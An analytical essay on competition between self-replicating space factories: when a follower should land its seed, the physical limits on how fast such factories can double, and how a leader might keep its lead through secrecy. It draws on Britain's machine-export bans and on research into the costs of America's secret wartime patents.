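A follower also has to decide when to stop improving its design and land a seed. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, studied a similar problem for starships. If ships keep getting faster, travellers who leave today may arrive to find that a later ship has overtaken them. But travellers who wait too long will also arrive late. The total time until arrival is

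t + τ₀ ÷ 2^(t ÷ h)

where t is the wait, τ₀ is how long the journey would take at today's speed, and h is the time it takes for the available speed to double.

Kennedy's example is a journey to Barnard's Star, six light years away. According to Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar travel, the journey would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second, and Kennedy considers what happens if speeds double every century. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his answer that a mission would arrive soonest if it waited about 635 years to leave and then travelled for 145.

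*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) calculates when waiting for faster vehicles stops being worthwhile. At speeds well below that of light, waiting stops paying off once the journey would take less than h ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44h, where h is the time top speeds take to double. Heller estimates from records of vehicles since 1804 that h has been about 15 years. If that continued, delaying a journey of less than about 22 years would only make the travellers arrive later, and the shortest combined waiting and travel time for Barnard's Star would fall from 780 years to about 160. Both figures depend heavily on a growth rate that may not last.

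For a follower in space industry, the year it catches up with the leader replaces the arrival date. Suppose the follower could choose among three designs that become available at different times.

| Follower lands its seed in | Doubling time | Draws level in |
|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 9 months | Year 16 |
| Year 6 | 6 months | Year 12 |
| Year 10 | 5 months | Year 17 |

If it can land only one seed and never upgrade it, it should wait for the six-month design but not for the five-month one.

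But a factory can be upgraded, whereas Kennedy (2013) notes that starship travellers' technology stays at the same level once they leave. A follower could land the nine-month seed in year four and have about 635 tonnes of machines by year six. If it then used them to build machines of the six-month design, it would draw level around year ten, two years sooner than by waiting. Waiting makes sense mainly if the follower can't afford an early seed, or if the early machines couldn't build the later ones.

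Waiting can also delay the better design. A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that if everybody put off buying computers until faster ones appeared, the sales that pay for progress would collapse. Similarly, a follower that had never run a replicator might struggle to design a faster one.

### How fast a replicator could double

Some living things double faster than the fruit flies that Davidson and Hadshar mention. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, floating duckweed can double in less than two days, and one species of bacterium in less than ten minutes. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) estimates a minimum doubling time for chemical self-replicators from the constants of physics. Like fruit flies, these organisms are weak evidence about how fast a factory could double, and they grow quickly only when water and nutrients are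 already available.

The lunar bootstrapping plan by Metzger and colleagues is more relevant. They consider its growth rates reasonable because each set of equipment makes at most two new sets a year. Even if every new set were used for further growth, the industry would double only about every seven and a half months.

Before a power source can support growth, it must generate enough energy to make its own replacement. The time this takes is its energy payback time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* argues that an economy running on solar panels could not grow faster than the panels' payback time allows, even if everything else were free. That time depends on how much material the panels need and how much energy it takes to produce each kilogram of it.

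The same calculation gives a rough limit for a whole factory. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* puts the electricity needed for simple aluminium production at 80 megajoules a kilogram. At its nominal 1.7 megawatts, the 100-tonne NASA seed could make its own mass in aluminium in about eight weeks. To copy itself in six months, it would have to use less than about 270 megajoules a kilogram on average, including mining, shaping and assembly. Materials such as highly purified silicon could quickly push the average above that.

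More power would help, but the factory has to copy the power station too. Ellery assumes 2 megawatts for each 20-tonne factory module, nearly six times as much per tonne as the NASA design. He prefers nuclear power because it also works during the lunar night, which lasts about two weeks at most sites. A nuclear plant a little larger than this typically weighs 16 kilograms per kilowatt. At that ratio, the power station would weigh 32 tonnes, more than the module it powers.

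If a follower halved its doubling time by running the same processes twice as fast, it would need about twice as much power and twice as much cooling. Nearly all the energy a factory uses ends up as heat, and in a vacuum the factory has to radiate most of it away. Some turbines turn only about a seventh of their heat into electricity, so a 2-megawatt station using one would have to get rid of 12 megawatts of heat, and its radiators would weigh 12 tonnes even at 1 kilogram per kilowatt. Doubling the radiators' absolute temperature can cut their mass to a sixteenth, but it makes the engine harder to run.

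Factories that spread across the asteroid belt have to send their copies to new sites, and the travel time limits how fast the industry can double. If each factory makes a copy every six months, and each copy travels for six months before it starts work, the industry doubles about every eight and a half months. Cutting the copying time to one month, with the same travel time, would shorten the doubling time only to about three months. A follower with very fast replicators would therefore do better to stay on one large body, such as the Moon, until it ran out of room.

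Most of the machines in a factory could copy themselves quickly, but the slowest could take much longer. In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, a machine that rolls steel plate produces its own mass in two days, and the estimate for a complete manufacturing process is 12 to 20 days. One of the fine metal printers the paper lists weighs 600 kilograms and prints at most 5 cubic centimetres an hour. At that rate, it would take about 21 months to print its own weight in steel.

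The factory could compensate for slow printers by having more of them. If these printers had to make 1 percent of each copy's mass, a factory that doubled every six months would need about 3.5 percent of its mass in printers. If they had to make 10 percent, they would account for about a third of the factory's mass.

Extra machines can't shorten steps that have to happen in order, such as laying foundations, installing a furnace and then testing it. Including construction delays raises AI Frontiers' estimate of the doubling time from about one year to somewhat under two. Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in ten months, and Epoch AI reports that the fastest factories in China take six to nine months to build. A follower that wanted to double every six months would have to match the quickest of these on the Moon, or build in small modules that could each start work as soon as they were finished.

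## Choosing secrecy and design features that protect a lead

A leader can organise its industry from the start, before any rival lands a faster seed, so that its files, machines and engineers are less useful to anyone who takes them. In the running example, every extra year of delay doubles the lead, so a precaution can be worthwhile even if a determined follower eventually gets around it. But precautions can also slow the leader's own growth, and that harm may outweigh the benefit.

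### Separating the know-how from the designs

The leader could keep the drawings of its machines in one archive and its closure know-how, such as test and repair records, in another. A thief who copied only the drawings would still face years of trial and error. The separation offers little protection if a rival hires a senior engineer, who may know both. It also fails if the leader trains one AI model on both archives, since anyone who stole the model would get much of their contents.

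Dividing the know-how among teams makes it harder for the follower to obtain by hiring, because it must recruit from every team. It could still approach the few managers who coordinate the teams, or capture a complete factory. The division would also slow the leader in fixing faults that involve several teams. If a motor keeps failing, the cause might be the metal, the winding or the test equipment, and with ten teams there are 45 pairs that may need to compare notes. Los Alamos faced the same tradeoff during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. But Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held regular meetings where they discussed each other's work, and the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs was free to attend.

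The leader can also keep process settings, such as furnace temperatures, out of any hardware that leaves its control. This makes a purchased or captured machine less useful, but the follower may rediscover the settings. Suppose a refinery has six settings with ten plausible values each, and a trial takes a week. If the follower can adjust the settings one at a time, it needs 60 trials, which take about 14 months with one refinery or six weeks with ten. If every setting affects all the others, there are a million combinations, though the follower needs only one that works. Secret settings protect the leader best when very few combinations work, but a factory that sensitive would also be hard for the leader to keep running.

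### Running plants where rivals cannot look inside

A remote lunar plant would be much harder to visit than a factory on Earth. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty gives rivals some access, since it requires installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to be open to representatives of other member countries, on a basis of reciprocity and after reasonable notice. But a follower with no installation of its own would have little to offer in return, and the leader could object that a visit was unsafe. The rule may not cover a free-flying factory.

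Distance would hide the industry's workings better than its size, because a spacecraft passing overhead could count machines and measure their waste heat. It would not protect files or engineers on Earth. Rivals that could not see inside might also assume the worst, giving them more reason to attack.

### Britain's bans on emigrating artisans and exported machines

Britain tried for more than a century to protect its industrial lead by law. In the 1690s Parliament banned the export of machines for knitting silk stockings, and in 1718 it made recruiting artisans for work abroad a crime, but France recruited them anyway. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, John Holker, who was born near Manchester, spent decades collecting tools and samples for the French government and enticing experienced English workmen to France. Parliament responded with more bans, which by 1786 covered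 textile and metalworking equipment as well as machines for making paper, glass, pottery and leather (Jeremy 1977, *Damming the Flood*).

These laws did not stop Samuel Slater. He had been apprenticed in Derbyshire to Jedediah Strutt, a business partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered machines had transformed cotton spinning. In 1789, aged 21, Slater sailed for the United States, having memorized the designs. Moses Brown, a merchant in Rhode Island, already had American copies of English spinning machines but could not get them to work. He hired Slater, who had a water-powered mill running in Pawtucket by the end of 1790. Slater eventually owned 13 mills.

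Customs officers could search luggage for drawings and machine parts, but Slater didn't need either. Even so, his mill started 19 years after Arkwright's first one. Nobody can say how much of that delay came from the bans, since America also had few skilled mechanics and little money to invest in factories. In an industry that doubled every year, a 19-year delay would leave the leader more than 500,000 times larger than the latecomer, so even an imperfect ban could be worth far more to a leader in space than it was to Britain.

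In 1824 a parliamentary committee concluded that stopping determined artisans from leaving Britain was "extremely difficult, if not impossible", according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. The committee also found that many British artisans were staying abroad because they wrongly believed they would be punished if they returned. Parliament repealed the law against artisans emigrating that year. The mathematician Charles Babbage later wrote in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) that the law had done more to keep emigrants from coming home than to keep others from leaving.

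The ban on exporting machinery lasted until 1843, but the government granted more and more exceptions. Exporters sent machines abroad in pieces and used one licence for several shipments, so customs officers struggled to tell whether the parts matched the licence. Seized parts were worthless without the rest of the machine, so the owners could often buy them back for very little and then export them. Jeremy describes the policy as increasingly contradictory and unenforceable, despite the officials' ingenuity. By the end, the Treasury was allowing the export of most of the machines on the banned list, according to the House of Lords debate in Hansard.

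The ban still made machines more expensive abroad. According to Hansard, William Gladstone, the minister who introduced the repeal, told the Commons that foreign manufacturers had once paid 50 percent more for machines than British manufacturers did, because they depended on smuggling. They now paid 20 to 30 percent more for machines of equal quality made abroad. He thought the difference hardly mattered because machinery made up at most 5 percent of the value of the goods, so repeal would lower foreign costs by at most half a percent.

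That argument would not apply to replicators. Their main product is more machinery, so anything that made a follower's machines harder to build would lengthen its doubling time.

Refusing to sell machines also encouraged foreigners to make their own. Belgian exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although Gladstone acknowledged that 1838 was an unusually speculative year. Manufacturers in Zurich reportedly stopped making cotton machinery once Britain relaxed its ban and they could buy Lancashire's machines. Gladstone got much of this evidence from British machine makers who wanted the ban lifted, but Belgian makers gave a similar account, complaining that British competition was now taking over their home market.

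A leader in space could weaken a follower's commercial reasons for building its own industry by selling cheap satellites or electricity, but not by selling seed factories. A country that wanted independence or military strength would still have reason to build its own industry.

Charles Hindley, who opposed the repeal, said the ban could be enforced. He proposed making every machine maker submit a list of the machines it built, since the workers and the whole district knew when an order was for export. This would have been difficult with hundreds of British workshops, but a leader with 16 seed factories could easily count them. The leader could stop unauthorised sales of complete factories much more reliably than it could stop engineers from talking.

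### Replacing designs before rivals can copy them

Babbage thought Britain would stay ahead by improving its machines faster than foreigners could copy them. In his example, a foreign manufacturer first notices a new machine when the price of the product falls. He examines the product, writes letters, tries to visit the factory and questions its workers, and then has to build the machine with worse tools. If this takes two or three years, the inventor has already recovered much of the cost and can cut prices again. Babbage quotes a witness who said that a cotton manufacturer who had left Manchester seven years earlier and not kept up would be driven out of the market by those who stayed.

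Frequent redesign makes stolen files, captured machines and the knowledge of hired engineers go out of date sooner. Suppose the leader's industry doubles once in its first year, 1.1 times in its second, 1.2 times in its third, and so on. A follower that copies every design three years late completes 0.3 fewer doublings a year than the leader, so the ratio of the leader's size to the follower's grows eightfold every ten years. If the follower copies designs only one year late, the ratio doubles in the same period.

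Even an outdated seed can start an industry, so redesign does not keep the follower out. It also does not help against a follower that develops its own faster design, unless the leader's next design is at least as fast. Each change can disrupt production loops that took years to close. If switching designs sets the leader back five weeks' growth and then adds a tenth of a doubling a year, the leader needs about a year to make up the lost growth.

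Britain's experience suggests that continual improvement mostly delays competitors rather than defeating them. Babbage also quotes a parliamentary report that expected British manufacturers to keep their superiority "for ages". Gladstone said that in 1825 hardly any machinery was made abroad, yet Belgium was a substantial exporter within 13 years.

### What secrecy did to American wartime inventions

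During the Second World War, the United States Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 patent applications secret, roughly one in 25 of those it received. Inventors who disobeyed could lose their patent rights, pay a $10,000 fine and spend two years in prison. The government lifted nearly all the orders at the end of November 1945. Gross (2022) used this episode in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* to measure how well secrecy worked and what harm it did.

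Gross tested for leaks by taking technical words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war and tracking how often they appeared in books and other patents. Words from secret patents, such as "radar" and "penicillin", were no more common than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped and stayed high. Words from patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open had no such jump in books.

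The orders therefore seem to have kept the inventions out of print, although other wartime security rules probably helped. The test cannot detect spying, and Gross excluded the atomic bomb project's patents.

Secrecy also discouraged later work. Firms that had a large share of their wartime patent applications ordered secret were more likely to stop patenting in those fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts. Gross considers it less likely that firms kept inventing without applying for patents, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones. Almost none of the new chemical terms in Du Pont's secret patents appeared in its 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, compared with about 10 percent of those in its ordinary patents.

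Other inventors built less on patents that had stayed secret for longer. Among secret patents from firms without government research contracts, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which had been secret for longer, after allowing for differences between fields and years. Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions that followed within a few years, which suggests that secrecy delayed or prevented early improvements.

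Gross found no such loss for firms with government research contracts, possibly because they could ask permission to share secret inventions with trusted suppliers. A leader in space could similarly share knowledge among its own plants while keeping it from outsiders, but each additional person with access would add to the risk of a leak.

### What secrecy would cost the leader

Slower learning could cancel the benefit of a longer delay. Suppose secrecy postpones the follower's start from year four to year six but lengthens the leader's doubling time from 12 months to 15. The leader is then 28 times as large when the follower starts, rather than 16 times as large without secrecy. But if the follower's industry doubles every 12 months, the lead shrinks to 16-fold by year ten, and the follower catches up in year thirty.

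Secrecy can also hide dangers from the people who need to know about them. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at the wartime uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know that enriched uranium in water could start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts than dry uranium. Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the Oak Ridge staff learned how the process worked. A safety reviewer at a seed factory might likewise see only one section and miss a fault caused by two sections working together. The fault would spread with every copy, so if all 16 seeds had it in year four, 256 would have it by year eight.

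Keeping the know-how at one site makes it easier to guard but also easier to lose. If a fire or attack has a 2 percent chance of destroying the site each year, the chance of losing it within 20 years is about a third. A second archive would greatly reduce that risk but give thieves another target. Similarly, relying on one trusted supplier limits how many outsiders learn what the factory needs, but one strike or accident at that supplier can stop the factory's growth.

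A leader that refuses to sell also loses the income from those sales. British machine makers told Gladstone that relaxing the export ban would bring Lancashire at least £300,000 of orders, and that otherwise they would get no more than a tenth of that. Babbage objected that the ban sacrificed machine makers for the supposed benefit of machine users.

A single owner could accept all these drawbacks if it expected a longer lead to outweigh them. Competing firms probably could not, because each would lose sales while others got most of the benefit of a longer national lead. They would also hide their discoveries from each other, so the leading country would learn more slowly without necessarily leaking less. Forethought considers it unrealistic to keep every copy of a physical product, such as a chip, phone or robot, away from rivals. This is persuasive for goods that many firms sell on Earth,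 but much less so for lunar machines that their owner never sells.

A government could compensate firms for lost sales and make them share discoveries with each other, but members of such a group might doubt that it would last. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49, nothing obvious stops 26 of the 51 from later doing the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold such a group together and a national government could stop its own firms from breaking away. A secretive alliance of several countries therefore looks more fragile than a single country with firm control over its industry.

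### Comparing three designs

The factory's design also determines which precautions the leader can use. A fully closed factory needs no imports, but this makes it more useful to a thief. The table rates how well three imagined designs would protect a lead. The ratings are judgements and assume that the leader controls the supply of suitable chips and stores its secret settings outside the factory.

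| Route to catching up | Fully closed and self-contained | Closed but dependent on secret settings | Dependent on imported chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a working factory | Weak: one captured factory can build the rest | Moderate: the follower has to rediscover the settings | Strong: growth stops when the chips run out |
| Hiring engineers | Weak: a small group may understand every production loop | Weak, or moderate if the leader divides the settings among teams | Moderate: engineers bring skills but not a chip industry |
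| Purchase | Weak: a single sale is enough | Moderate: the seller can withhold settings, but the buyer can experiment | Strong until the buyer finds or makes other chips |
| Leapfrogging | Moderate: the leader can switch to a faster design without waiting for imports | Weak: a new design may not need the settings, and secrecy slows the leader's own research | Weak: a design that needs no chips could keep doubling after the leader's growth slows |
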